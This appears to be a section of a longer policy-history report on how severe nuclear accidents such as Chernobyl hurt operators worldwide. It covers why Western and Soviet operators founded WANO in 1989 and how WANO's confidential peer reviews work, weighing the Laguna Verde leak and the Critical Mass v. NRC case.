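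Her method also makes it too easy to find an effect. For each country, she ran 30,504 regressions with different assumptions about how many years each accident's influence lasted, and kept the durations that fitted best. Some results are implausible, as she acknowledges. For example, a 1969 accident at Lucens, in Switzerland, appears to have held back construction in China for decades. The study provides reasonable evidence that Chernobyl slowed construction, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

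Csereklyei also checked whether the decline lasted longest in countries near Chernobyl, as it should have if fear of fallout explained it. She found no clear relationship between how long the decline lasted and the distance from the plant to a country's capital.

### What would have happened anyway

Nuclear construction was already declining before the accidents. Demand for electricity from large power plants grew by 6 to 7 per cent a year in the 1960s but weakened after the 1973 oil crisis. Inflation and high interest rates made reactors expensive to finance, and construction starts worldwide began to fall in 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* counts 117 cancelled American orders between 1972 and 1990, but some were cancelled before the accident and others would probably have been cancelled without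 it.

State commissions could let a utility recover its losses on a cancelled plant by charging customers more, so the loss to nuclear power as a whole could be much greater than the loss to the company's shareholders.

Reactor construction in France fell sharply after 1986. In Csereklyei's model, this is an effect of Chernobyl, but France would have needed few new reactors in any case. Nuclear plants already supplied about two-thirds of the country's electricity by then, and operators sometimes ran them below capacity because demand was too low.

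Other countries kept building reactors. Csereklyei found that Chernobyl had no negative effect in Japan, and that its effect ended in China by 1995 and in South Korea by 2005. Japan and South Korea had little fuel of their own and could not easily import electricity, so giving up nuclear power would have hurt them more than it hurt Italy. After Fukushima, China went ahead with a large nuclear expansion.

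These cases are evidence against a universal effect, but they don't account for the share-price losses. Investors had known about the slump of the 1970s for years before the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, so share prices presumably already reflected it. The slump may even have made American companies more vulnerable, since those with expensive unfinished plants lost the most.

### How much of the slogan is true

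An accident anywhere does not always threaten nuclear power everywhere. Csereklyei lists the Lucens accident at the same severity level as Three Mile Island, but Lucens attracted little attention and had no negative effect on construction worldwide. The Soviet authorities kept several serious accidents secret, and an accident can't turn voters in another country against nuclear power if they never hear about it. Even after Chernobyl and Fukushima, some governments carried on with their plans.

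The evidence suggests that a severe, well-publicised accident can cost operators abroad money even if their reactors have a different design, especially when they still need permission to open a plant or to recover its cost. Investors distinguished between companies, but a company with a safer type of reactor could still be among the worst hit.

Accidents elsewhere can matter to an operator even if each one causes it only a small loss. Suppose a company owns one of the world's 460 reactors, all equally risky. Even if an accident at its own reactor would wipe out its entire share value, accidents elsewhere would make up most of its expected loss if each permanently cut that value by more than about 0.2 per cent. American utilities lost roughly ten times that percentage in the three days after Chernobyl, although nobody knows how much of the loss was permanent. An event study of a single accident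 could not reliably detect a loss of 0.2 per cent, so the lack of a clear American result after Fukushima does not mean that American operators had nothing at stake.

The stake was larger within Japan. TEPCO's own shares must have lost about 65 per cent in the first week, judging by how much the average changes when TEPCO is left out. The other eight operators lost about a twentieth as much on average, though they did not run the plant where the accident happened.

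Operators also can't count on their government to keep its nuclear policy after an accident elsewhere. In December 2010, Germany extended the lives of its reactors by an average of 12 years, but three months later it began shutting them down.

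## Why Western and Soviet-bloc operators joined forces in 1989

Western operators first responded to Chernobyl by pointing out that their own reactors were different. Lord Marshall, a physicist, chaired the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state company that generated electricity for England and Wales. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, he told British politicians and nuclear executives that the Chernobyl reactor's design had no counterpart in the West and could never have obtained a British licence. By the end of the month he acknowledged that the accident had badly shaken public confidence in nuclear power (Fishlock and Roberts, *Walter C. Marshall*, 2019).

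Marshall's point about the design was sound. *Nuclear power performance & safety* (Bennett, Fischer and Nechaev, 1987) reports that almost every country with nuclear plants examined the accident and concluded that it would not happen in other types of reactor. But at the conference the paper describes, Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that only a sustained record of safe operation worldwide could help overcome the public's fears. If he was right, Western operators also needed Soviet plants to run safely.

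### From Vienna to Paris

The Soviet government gave its account of the accident at a special IAEA conference in Vienna in August 1986. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, showed colour film of the burning core, admitted several weaknesses in the design and asked for Western help. Marshall led the British delegation. Fishlock and Roberts credit him with a leading role in helping the Soviet government to change its RBMK reactors and how staff ran them.

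Governments made some of the early contacts. American officials spent two weeks in the Soviet Union in March 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety* called this the first visit by American experts to Soviet nuclear facilities in ten years. By that autumn, Soviet engineers had made the RBMK's control rods enter the core about 1.7 times as fast. They were also leaving more rods in the core and gradually introducing fuel with higher enrichment. Bennett and colleagues considered the reactors much safer as a result, although boiling could still increase their power. The redesign was therefore under way before the operators had an association, but Western operators could still offer their experience of running plants.

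Bill Lee, the head of Duke Power in North Carolina, had been INPO's first chairman. After Chernobyl he set out to create a similar worldwide body. Bowman and Holmes (2010), in *William S. Lee*, say his reason was that "radiation knows no national boundaries". But Marshall's worry about public confidence is a better reason for an American utility to get involved, since fallout from a Soviet plant was hardly a threat to Duke's business.

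The operators held their planning meeting in Paris in October 1987. Zack Pate, then president of INPO, recalled in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002) that top executives came from 29 countries and that virtually all committed to the need for an international safety organization. According to the IAEA's record, Marshall told its General Conference in September 1990 that American utilities had seen the need first, followed by the French operator EDF and other Europeans. He said the Soviet operators accepted the need in Paris, where everyone agreed to the organization in principle.

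Settling the details took about another year. In August 1988, INPO told American regulators that the Soviet Union would host the first meeting in May 1989. It was also seeking federal agencies' permission to share information with the other signatories (Nuclear Regulatory Commission memorandum, 1988). By that autumn, Marshall was chairing the steering group that drafted the charter (Mayer, Harper and Powell, 2009, *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Walter Charles Marshall*).

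The third founder was Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic power. The World Nuclear Power Museum's *First Chairman* (2024), a book of recollections about Marshall, names him alongside Marshall and Lee as an initiator. There is less evidence of what he did personally, but his post presumably allowed him to commit the Soviet plants as a group, which no plant manager could have done.

### The Moscow charter

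On 15 May 1989 the operators met in Moscow to sign. Fishlock and Roberts count 139 signatories, while the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that nearly all of 150 operating authorities had gathered there. These figures may well be compatible. The Chinese and Romanian utilities, which had no working nuclear plants, had not yet joined.

According to Fishlock and Roberts, Marshall warned the signatories that public trust in their industry "will not survive another accident as severe as Chernobyl". The members elected him chairman of the governing board, and Lee became WANO's president.

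One signatory of the charter was the Omaha Public Power District, the owner of the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. *Fort Calhoun Station* (Lukowski, 2017) describes the charter as an agreement to share information about safe and reliable operation and to give details of abnormal events and mishaps. Marshall described the second obligation more strictly in 1990. He said members had to report any incident to each other immediately and frankly, and nobody could publish the reports or give them to the press. He thought operators would otherwise find it hard to admit their mistakes.

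WANO would also run a shared database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact. Its regional centres and a small coordinating office in London supported this, but the members did most of the work. Its mission, as Nuclear Engineering International quoted it in 1998, was to improve safety by encouraging "communication, comparison, and emulation amongst its members".

Pate told the NRC that WANO had no peer review programme at first and carried out two trial reviews in each region in 1992 and 1993. So in 1989, members had promised to report their own failures, but WANO had no regular way to check whether they did.

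Governments had no formal part in WANO. The British energy department sent nobody to Moscow, and the minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the association was independent of government, though he supported its aims, according to Hansard (1989). The claim of independence was weaker for some members, since Lukonin was himself a government minister.

On 6 June, three weeks after the ceremony, Marshall and Blix signed a memorandum in Vienna. As Spicer explained in Hansard (1989), it provided for WANO and the IAEA to exchange technical reports and reviews of operating experience, and to take part in each other's meetings where both would benefit.

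### What each side had to lose

Marshall's company was about to build a £6 billion series of pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the world. Marshall had spent years preparing the way for them, and in March 1987 the British government approved the first, at Sizewell on the east coast of England. Another severe accident could have stopped the programme before most of the reactors were built.

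The government abandoned the rest of the series in 1989, although no accident had prompted it. It was preparing to sell the electricity industry to private investors, and the new reactors did not meet investors' financial criteria. Marshall left the CEGB soon afterwards, and Lee proposed that he become WANO's executive chairman. Marshall therefore worked hardest for WANO when he no longer ran a company with a stake in its success.

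American utilities were building fewer new plants, but they had about 100 working reactors to protect. Duke Power alone had brought seven into service in the 1970s and 1980s. After Three Mile Island, Lee had already faced political calls to shut American plants. EDF arguably had even more at risk, because France relied on nuclear plants for most of its electricity.

The Soviet Union had the largest expansion plans, and even after Chernobyl its government intended to increase nuclear output fivefold by 2000. Romanov, an official at a nuclear information institute in Moscow, recalls that the Soviet public had once responded well to experts' claims that nuclear power was safe. After the accident, and with the press freer to report opposition, the government began to lose local arguments about new plants.

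The Spectator (1988) reported in March that public pressure had halted two new nuclear stations within a few months. The government also scrapped a plant at Krasnodar, in southern Russia, after spending $43 million on it, because residents firmly opposed it. Time's *Pulling the Plug On a Nuke* cites a Soviet newspaper's report of fierce protests in about two dozen other places. In December 1988 Lukonin listed six cancelled projects. He blamed earthquake risks and stricter rules, although official media had attributed several of the cancellations to public opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Scrap 6 Nuclear Power Plant Projects* (1988).

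These cancellations significantly slowed the programme. *The USSR nuclear power*, a conference paper from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, reports that Soviet nuclear capacity grew by only 5 gigawatts in the five years after Chernobyl, compared with about 28 gigawatts already in service. Lukonin therefore faced some of the same public opposition as Marshall, but his ministry also had to answer for the accident.

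### Early exchange visits

Scientists, designers and regulators from East and West had often worked together before 1989, but the people who ran the plants had rarely met. Marshall told the IAEA that a Soviet station manager would not normally have expected to visit a Western plant. He set a target for WANO that every plant in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe would take part in at least one exchange by April 1991.

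One of the early exchanges paired Zaporizhzhia, in Soviet Ukraine, with an American plant run by Duke Power. The visits lasted two weeks. Afterwards the plants agreed to repeat them for three months and to choose the subjects in advance. According to Marshall, neither he nor WANO's offices had suggested this, and the exchange of information was turning into technical assistance. Government inspectors were making similar trips. Callan and Brochman's *Final Trip Report on Inspector Exchange with the USSR* describes a separate visit by American regulators to Zaporizhzhia in the summer of 1989.

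In September 1991, Anatoly Kontsevoy, the director of WANO's Moscow centre, visited Fort Calhoun and watched INPO evaluate the plant because he was considering a similar system for the Soviet Union. The following summer, managers from the Hatch plant in Georgia travelled to Smolensk, which had three RBMKs. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* lists Hatch's heads of operations, maintenance and training among the team, who could compare daily routines as well as equipment.

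Some of the differences had little to do with reactors. In 1994 the director of the Khmelnytskyi plant in Ukraine visited Fort Calhoun and found that its main components were the same as those at his own plant. But he employed 5,500 people, only 1,200 of whom were needed to run the plant. The others worked elsewhere in the town, for example at its hotel and swimming pool. The plant also heated the town, which had no heat or hot water when the reactor stopped for refuelling. An American manager would not have had to consider that when deciding whether to shut down a reactor.

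### Fear of another accident

The founders said they joined forces because they had a shared stake in preventing another accident. In his 1990 speech, Marshall said that WANO's members were "bound together by the fear" that a management error at one of them would cause another accident, and that each had a powerful interest in how the others managed their plants.

Marshall was promoting WANO when he made these remarks, so the operators' actions are better evidence of their motives. They invited the organization that had run Chernobyl to join and tried to reach every Soviet-bloc plant, as one would expect from companies that feared another operator's accident. Western operators could have left those plants out if they had only wanted to learn from each other.

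Operators also organized on the same geographic scale as the damage to their industry. Three Mile Island mainly damaged nuclear power in the United States, and American utilities responded by founding a national body. Chernobyl slowed construction in many countries, and operators from those countries then founded an international one.

But a shared stake does not remove the temptation to free-ride. The share-price losses after Chernobyl give a rough idea of how much an American utility might have been willing to pay. Aktar's 99 utilities lost more than $7 billion between them in three days. Suppose that all of WANO's work together cut the annual chance of a similar accident by 1 in 1,000, an invented figure, and that the loss would have been permanent. The benefit to the average utility would be:

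*$7 billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 99 = about $70,000 a year*

A utility would gain from a joint scheme that cost it less than this, though it would gain slightly more by leaving the work to others. But the sum involved is small for a power company, and a few other utilities could have kept the scheme going without it. A utility might also send engineers abroad because they would learn something useful, or because its chief executive did not want to be the only one to refuse.

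On these figures, few utilities would have paid to rebuild Soviet reactors. Operators began with visits and reports, which were fairly cheap. Mayer and colleagues record that Marshall lobbied Western governments for financial and technical aid for the expensive improvements. The shared stake seems to have been strong enough for operators to start an association, but not for them to pay for the largest repairs.

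Cooperation among WANO's members outlasted the publicity around its founding. By 1998, some members were facing more competition as governments opened their electricity markets. Vince Madden, who ran WANO's London office, told Nuclear Engineering International that competition had not reduced the exchange of information, because executives recognised their "shared vulnerability". By then, all members had agreed to show each other their individual plants' performance figures. Madden had an interest in saying so, but the agreement is evidence that cooperation had deepened.

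### Publicity

A more cynical explanation is that operators wanted to look as though they were doing something. Newspapers reported in 1989 that WANO's aims included improving the industry's public image. Marshall, its first chairman, was also unusually good at publicity. In 1984 the CEGB had invited the public to watch a locomotive crash at full speed into a flask for transporting nuclear waste, to prove that the flask would survive. After Chernobyl, Marshall spent much of his time repairing the image of nuclear power, and his warning in Moscow was about public confidence.

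WANO's early weakness makes this explanation more plausible, because operators could sign the charter in front of the world's press without agreeing to inspections or penalties. The chemical industry's programme after Bhopal also gives reason for suspicion, since its members appear to have improved their reputation without cutting pollution any faster than other companies.

WANO was probably not designed mainly for publicity, since its members gave each other detailed accounts of their mistakes and kept them from the press. An exchange of maintenance managers between Georgia and Smolensk was also unlikely to change many people's minds about nuclear power. And Western operators had just been telling the public how different they were from the operator of Chernobyl, so joining an association with it was a poor way to improve their image.

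Western operators' desire for a better image overlapped with their fear of another accident, because an accident abroad harmed them largely through public opinion. WANO's confidential reports and its attention to Soviet plants suggest that preventing another accident, rather than changing public opinion directly, was at least a large part of the purpose.

### Keeping international regulators away

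Chernobyl also strengthened the case for international safety rules, because its fallout had crossed borders. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for an international nuclear safety regime. Operators already answered to national regulators and might not have welcomed another set of inspectors. A voluntary association would let them tell governments they were dealing with the problem themselves.

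Marshall's 1990 speech fits this explanation quite well. He stressed that WANO was not an intergovernmental body, and certainly not an association of regulators. He argued that good technology and detailed regulation had not prevented Three Mile Island, and that whether an accident happened depended on operators, not governments. Operators' dislike of official interference was so familiar that the IAEA's head joked about it at a WANO meeting in Paris, thanking them for inviting him even though he represented "not one but some 120 governments" (IAEA, *The International Framework For Nuclear Power*).

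None of this proves that the founders wanted to prevent new rules. Marshall's argument was also a reasonable conclusion to draw from Three Mile Island, where operators had no way to pass on warnings. Lee knew from experience that a voluntary body might not keep regulators away, since the NRC had imposed many new requirements after American utilities set up INPO.

Some governments also opposed binding rules. At the same IAEA conference, the French delegate, Rouvillois, insisted that only the country that requested a safety review could decide how to act on it, and that the results were "neither a warning nor an injunction". Because its government took this position, EDF hardly needed WANO to protect it from international inspectors. Operators elsewhere may have been more worried, but the evidence for this motive is much weaker than for the first two.

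### Soviet need and glasnost

WANO needed Soviet consent to include Soviet plants, and for most of the Cold War that would have been very hard to get. Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, glasnost, made it possible. Legasov asked for help in August 1986, and the Soviet Union hosted WANO's founding ceremony in 1989. The Soviet nuclear industry needed to prevent another accident and regain its own public's trust. Western operators had useful experience, and their willingness to work with Soviet plants may have made those plants look more respectable.

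This explains the Soviet side better than the Western one. In Marshall's account, American utilities proposed the organization and Soviet operators accepted it more than a year after Chernobyl. He might have been inclined to credit his own side, but American documents from after the founding show a similar pattern.

In September 1989 the US Energy Secretary, James Watkins, told his Soviet counterpart that the operating safety of Soviet plants had to improve significantly, and offered help. The Department of Energy (1989) then asked INPO to take part, though Watkins did not yet know whether the Soviet government would accept. His staff described existing exchanges between the two governments as mostly passive, and wanted American plant operators to lead the new effort. They also noted that the Defense Department might object, for fear that safer civilian plants would help the Soviet Union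 run its military reactors.

Watkins's list of subjects shows what the Americans thought they could teach. It included accurate drawings of each plant as built, better training, the analysis of minor faults that could lead to accidents, and new emergency procedures. Before Three Mile Island, American control-room staff had to identify the kind of accident before they could find the right instructions. The newer procedures started from symptoms, such as a fall in pressure, so staff could respond before they knew the cause.

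The Americans were therefore at least as eager to give this help as the Soviets were to receive it. Their eagerness is hard to explain by Soviet need alone, but it makes sense if American officials and operators thought another Soviet accident would hurt them too. The officials may have been thinking of diplomacy and fallout as well as the fortunes of American utilities.

### What the timing can and cannot settle

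It is hard to choose between these explanations based on when WANO was founded, because Chernobyl alarmed Western operators, embarrassed the Soviet government, damaged the industry's image and encouraged talk of international rules at about the same time. Gorbachev had come to power only a year before the accident. Nobody can say whether Western operators would have founded a similar body if the Soviet government had still refused to let foreigners into its plants.

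WANO's choice of members and the secrecy of their reports suggest that Western operators joined mainly because they feared the consequences of another accident, and that Soviet operators joined because they needed help and could at last accept it. Operators also openly aimed to improve the industry's image, but that does not explain why they kept the work confidential. The wish to avoid regulation may have influenced WANO's form, especially its distance from governments, without being why operators founded it.

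Private papers would be better evidence of the founders' motives than speeches, since the founders had every reason to talk about safety in public. Marshall's papers, about 1,850 items, are at Churchill College, Cambridge. They include his notes for meetings with British energy ministers and the prime minister from 1983 to 1989, when he might have discussed whether an operators' association could replace international rules.

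## How confidential peer review works

WANO's first review team went to Paks, in Hungary, in 1992, three years after members had promised to report their mistakes to each other. Hosting a review was voluntary then. Members must now host them, and WANO has completed more than 1,000, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

WANO does not publish its peer review reports, but a draft of one became public. In October and November 1999, a team visited Laguna Verde, a two-reactor plant on Mexico's Gulf coast. Early in 2000, engineers at the plant leaked about 200 pages of the team's notes to Greenpeace Mexico (Flynn, 2000, *Bernardo Salas, "bad element"*). Most of those who published accounts of the notes wanted the plant closed and picked out the worst passages, but they quoted enough to show how a team turns its observations into findings.

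### Choosing the team

A plant formally invites the reviewers, who treat its manager as their customer. Laguna Verde's owner, the state-run Federal Electricity Commission (CFE), and the plant's new management jointly requested the 1999 review. *La seguridad nuclear de Laguna Verde en cuestión* (Martínez Negrete, 2000) reports that the previous managers had lost their posts that year over irregularities in awarding contracts.

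Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Zaporizhzhia who served on a review in 2013, described the usual procedure in Nuclear Engineering International. A team has a leader and up to 25 reviewers from other members, if possible including someone from each of WANO's regions. The team at Laguna Verde had 18 reviewers. The leader must have reached plant manager level and have at least ten years' industry experience. The others need five years' experience and a post such as shift manager or department head.

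Reviewers tend to know the work they are watching. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) suggests that this helps them spot faults, since they may have tried the same solutions at their own plants. Members who lend staff are reimbursed only for direct costs, but the staff come back with new ideas.

Staff who review other plants also come back knowing what reviewers look for. In May 2003 Alexander Brovkov, an engineer at the South Ukraine plant, joined a review of the Balakovo plant in Russia. According to his account in WANO's magazine (WANO 2003), he then told his colleagues what to expect from their own review that summer, and they worked hard to prepare for it. Such preparation can improve a plant or just make it look better during the review.

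About six months before the visit, the host sends the team a package that includes performance figures, analyses of past faults and the plant's self-assessment. The team leader and a few reviewers also make a preliminary visit.

### Two weeks at the plant

The team spends at least ten working days on site. Two reviewers cover each area, such as maintenance or radiation protection, and the plant gives them a counterpart who answers their questions. They watch people work, check documents, interview staff and see how control-room crews handle simulated faults. Every day they compare notes and check their facts with plant staff.

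Reviewers judge the plant against WANO's "performance objectives and criteria", which Kovynev compared to a description of an ideal nuclear station. A plant can therefore satisfy its regulator and still receive a long list of criticisms.

The team looks at some design information as background but does not evaluate the plant's design (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). This is an important limit, considering how much the RBMK's design contributed to Chernobyl. Martínez Negrete made a similar complaint about Laguna Verde. The team's notes did not cover the system meant to limit pressure there in an accident, although critics had long doubted it.

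The notes often covered ordinary problems. In one control room a reviewer found labels made of masking tape, a temporary power cable that had been in place for more than ten years, and switches that staff had worked by hand since 1992 because the remote control was broken. The operator on duty said that he had not been trained in any of the room's procedures and that the plant repaired only the equipment it needed for production. The high-voltage equipment suggests that this room controlled only the plant's connection to the electricity grid, although Martínez Negrete took it for the main control room.

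### From an observation to a finding

When a reviewer brings an observation to the team, the others ask "so what?", and the reviewer has to explain how it could affect safety. The written statement must record a fact, not an opinion, and must never criticise a person. The team then groups related facts into an "area for improvement", a gap between the plant's performance and excellence that harms or could harm safety or reliability. For each one, the team describes how widespread the problem is, what it might lead to and what probably causes it.

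The team leader also softens blunt statements. At Laguna Verde, the conclusions were that the control room had some labelling problems, that its housekeeping could improve, and that the operator might lack adequate procedures in an emergency. A chief executive who read only these conclusions would hardly guess that the operator had said he had no training. Managers may accept mild criticism more readily but also feel less urgency about it.

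Some notes were harsher. After questioning an engineer, a supervisor and a manager about refuelling, the reviewers concluded that the plant's staff lacked basic knowledge of reactor engineering.

Before leaving, the team meets with the plant's managers to agree on the facts. An "exit representative" joins in the final days and makes sure the reviewers agree among themselves. The company's chief executive then receives the main findings directly at an exit meeting. In the procedure Wahlström and colleagues described in 2003, the team leader presented the finished report at this meeting, after another three to five weeks of work.

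The chief executive needs to attend because a plant manager may not control the money. Staff at Laguna Verde told the reviewers that, because of the budget, the plant sometimes ignored recommendations about the causes of faults.

Staff at WANO's regional centre check the report's quality and look for problems that have turned up at other plants. They can send experts to help. About two years later a smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, returns to see whether the plant has corrected the faults.

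### New reactors and head offices

WANO first reviewed reactors before start-up in 2003, at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne in Ukraine, according to its official history. A team visits before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction, and another team comes two years after the plant starts supplying electricity. The IAEA also reviews plants before start-up. According to WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025), the purposes of a pre-start-up visit include giving the chief executive an independent picture of whether the plant is ready and passing general findings to other operators and governments.

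Corporate reviews examine how decisions at a company's headquarters affect its plants. In July 2001, British Energy, which ran eight British nuclear stations, became the first operator outside North America to host one. The reviewers identified six areas for improvement. A team returned in June 2003 and found that the company was working on the right problems but had not improved much. David Gilchrist, a managing director, told WANO's magazine that the messages were "very hard" but the benefits "priceless".

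In 2003 WANO wanted every plant to have hosted a review by 2005, and to host another at least every six years. After Fukushima it moved towards a review every four years with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. EPRI Journal (2017) reported that corporate reviews take place every six years. WANO now also collects about 60 figures from each reactor every quarter. A growing maintenance backlog, for example, might show that a plant is declining long before the next review team arrives.

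### Warnings between visits

Members also learn from each other's accidents and near misses through WANO's event reports. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes two main kinds. A Significant Event Report analyses one serious event, and members are expected to consider whether the lessons apply to them. A Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER) contains recommendations that members are expected to carry out, and review teams check how well they have done so. WANO published the first SOER in 1998. It also circulates briefing sheets of less than two pages for staff to read before a particular job.

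The reports can change what reviewers look for. In 2003 WANO's warnings included a report on damage to the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse, an American plant. Mike Harrison, a manager at Sizewell B in England, noted that recent serious events had generally happened at plants with long records of good performance. He thought success had made their managers overconfident. WANO's governing board responded with a programme on decision-making, and review teams began to look more closely for overconfidence.

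Members can still ignore a warning. In September 1998 a control rod at Laguna Verde took longer than the permitted seven seconds to enter the core, because a rubber part in a valve had deteriorated. The reviewers said the fault was common in the industry and the plant could have foreseen it. The plant had not acted on information that already existed, whereas before Three Mile Island nobody had passed the warning on.

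### IAEA missions and regulators' inspections

The IAEA has sent its own teams to inspect plants since 1982. These Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions resemble WANO's reviews in length and in the people who take part, but the host government has to request them. The IAEA's public *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018* summarises results, and governments have published full reports, as Britain did for Sizewell B. Wahlström and colleagues think this publicity often makes the reports "quite diplomatic".

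A regulator can inspect a plant without an invitation. It compares the plant with legal requirements, and its power to intervene makes its inspections more formal than a peer review. An employee who admits a mistake to a regulator could be giving it grounds to act against the company.

| | WANO review | IAEA mission | Regulator's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | The operator, which has a duty to host one | The government | The regulator itself |
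| Standard | WANO's picture of an ideal plant | IAEA safety standards | National rules and the licence |
| Publicity | None | Often at least a summary | Varies by country |
| Power to compel changes | No | No | Yes |

### Who may see a report

WANO gives a peer review report only to the operator that hosted the review and to its own regional centres. The rules affect five groups:

- The operator's chief executive and managers receive the full report. They also get a confidential rating.
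- Other members receive general lessons drawn from many reviews. They do not receive the report on a particular plant, although the visiting reviewers obviously know what they saw there.
- Regulators get nothing from WANO. INPO, by contrast, has an agreement to share its reports with the NRC.
- Insurers get nothing from WANO either, though American insurers use INPO's ratings.
- The public sees only what an operator chooses to reveal, unless someone leaks the report.

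WANO's draft report on Laguna Verde included a request that readers destroy it and a statement that WANO would destroy its own copies. When Mexican legislators asked for the report, CFE's director, Alfredo Elías Ayub, replied that releasing it would infringe WANO's copyright. Greenpeace Mexico recounted the exchange in *Laguna Verde* (Este País, 2000).

### Critical Mass v. NRC

By agreeing to give its reports to the NRC, INPO risked making them public. The Freedom of Information Act gives Americans a right to see federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. INPO therefore supplied the reports on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent, as CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc* explains.

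The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for the reports. According to a later opinion by Judge Edwards, the NRC refused in 1984 and Critical Mass sued. The NRC relied on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, and argued that companies would stop supplying such reports if the agency published them.

A district court sided with the NRC, but in 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back. The judges wanted detailed facts showing how publication would reduce the NRC's access to the reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The district court ruled for the NRC again, but the appeals court reversed that decision in 1991.

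The full appeals court then reheard the case and, on 21 August 1992, ruled for the NRC. Under its new, simpler test, summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), commercial information is exempt if a company gave it to the government voluntarily and would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met both conditions, so the NRC no longer had to prove that publishing them would do harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

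The ruling gave INPO good legal protection, but it is weak evidence that confidentiality makes plants safer. The judges were interpreting an American statute, and the new test did not require them to settle what would happen if the NRC published the reports. Their decision also does not govern what regulators in other countries must do with a WANO report.

### Does secrecy lead to safer plants?

The safety argument for confidentiality is that staff will speak more openly if the public cannot read the report, their openness will help the reviewers find faults, and the plant will then correct those faults.

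There is fairly good evidence that staff speak candidly in confidential reviews. Staff who investigated faults at Laguna Verde told the reviewers that a senior committee often asked them to change a cause it did not like, and that they did not argue because it was unwise to oppose the system. Este País' *Laguna Verde* (2000), an analysis of the notes by the British consulting engineer John Large, quotes these remarks. The staff would probably not have said this at a public hearing.

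But these employees were afraid of their own bosses, who would receive the report. Bernardo Salas, a radiation engineer at the plant, had repeatedly reported irregularities to his superiors before the plant dismissed him in 1996. The managers said he had broken plant rules, and an arbitration board upheld the dismissal. Keeping a report from the public does not protect someone in his position, though leaving names out of it might. Confidentiality mainly protects the company, which can then let its staff talk with less risk to itself.

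Some companies have also published frank reviews, which shows that a review does not have to be secret to find serious faults. Two inquiries into Sweden's major nuclear utilities, held after an incident at Barsebäck in 1992, were public. In Canada, Ontario Hydro put a review of its plants on its website, and the review was so harsh that the company closed seven of its 19 reactors. These companies had decided to face their problems in public, though, and others might refuse.

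Outside reviewers can find problems that a plant has missed. Before the South Ukraine review in 2003, the deputy director was confident about fire protection, but the team found "significant room for further improvement". But a promise of confidentiality does not guarantee that managers will be open. Martínez Negrete says Laguna Verde hid some events from the reviewers. His example, which came from technicians at the plant, is a system for dealing with hydrogen after an accident. Staff had declared it out of order on 1 October 1999, the month the team arrived, because of wiring mistakes made during the plant's construction.

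The third step is the least certain. Wahlström and colleagues report that the same observations tend to recur in reviews. They suggest that the findings may be too abstract to act on, that the underlying problems may have no satisfactory solution, or that staff may be too busy with daily operations. WANO's staff agreed that observations recur and had no clear idea how best to fix this. At Laguna Verde, an internal safety group had made 120 recommendations and received no response from the rest of the plant. A plant could easily ignore a visiting team's recommendations in the same way.

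Publicity might help with this last step, since managers would know that people were watching. Suppose a plant has 100 faults. A confidential review finds 80 of them, and the plant corrects 60 per cent of those, or 48. A public review finds only 50, because staff are more guarded, but the plant corrects 90 per cent of those, or 45. In this invented example, the plant corrects slightly more faults after the confidential review. If it corrected only half of the 80, or 40, the public review would be more effective. The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether something other than public pressure can make operators act.

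### What outsiders cannot check

After the leak, CFE told Mexican legislators that WANO had rated Laguna Verde's performance acceptable. It cited a letter of 7 January 2000 in which the WANO director W. R. Kindley wrote that several American and Canadian plants were running at a similar level, with the full agreement of their governments, their owners and WANO. But Large concluded from the notes that the plant was heading for "institutional failure", in which many small weaknesses combine to defeat its safety systems. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, said his organization would demand that an American plant in this condition close until its owner had repaired it.

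Neither engineer based his judgement on a visit. Reviewers who compare a plant with an ideal would also be expected to list many faults, as CFE pointed out. But Lochbaum noted that owners had shut 23 American reactors for a year or more over the previous 15 years to repair problems like these. The legislators could not tell who was right without the full report, which CFE had refused to give them. Their request had not led to an outside check, but the leak helped to bring one about. In June 2000, three months after Greenpeace released the notes, CFE agreed to an audit by experts whom Greenpeace and a congressional committee would choose.

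Secrecy can also shield a weak plant from pressure to improve. Critical Mass obtained 56 INPO reports and evaluations and compared them with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Some difference is natural, because INPO aims for excellence and the NRC enforces rules. But people living near the plants could not judge for themselves whether a particular omission mattered.

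A third problem is that confidential review doesn't show the public when an operator has corrected its faults. The operator gains a safer plant, but, as in Tirole's model, it remains under suspicion if the public distrusts the industry. Operators might spend more on improvements if they got some credit for them.

### Releasing part of the findings

WANO reviews are additional to the regulator's inspections, so a confidential review takes nothing away from the public if the regulator does its job and publishes what it finds. This holds only as long as the regulator does not start to rely on the operators' system. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) records that in 1991 Congress asked GAO, its audit office, to check whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations and warnings in place of its own. The question mattered to the public because anyone could read an NRC notice, whereas INPO sent its warnings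 to its members.

Regulators can also see reports that the public cannot, as in the American arrangement. This lets someone outside the industry check that a plant has corrected its faults. But staff may be as wary of a regulator as of a newspaper, and a regulator that learns of a serious fault in confidence may find it awkward to explain why it ordered the plant to fix the fault.

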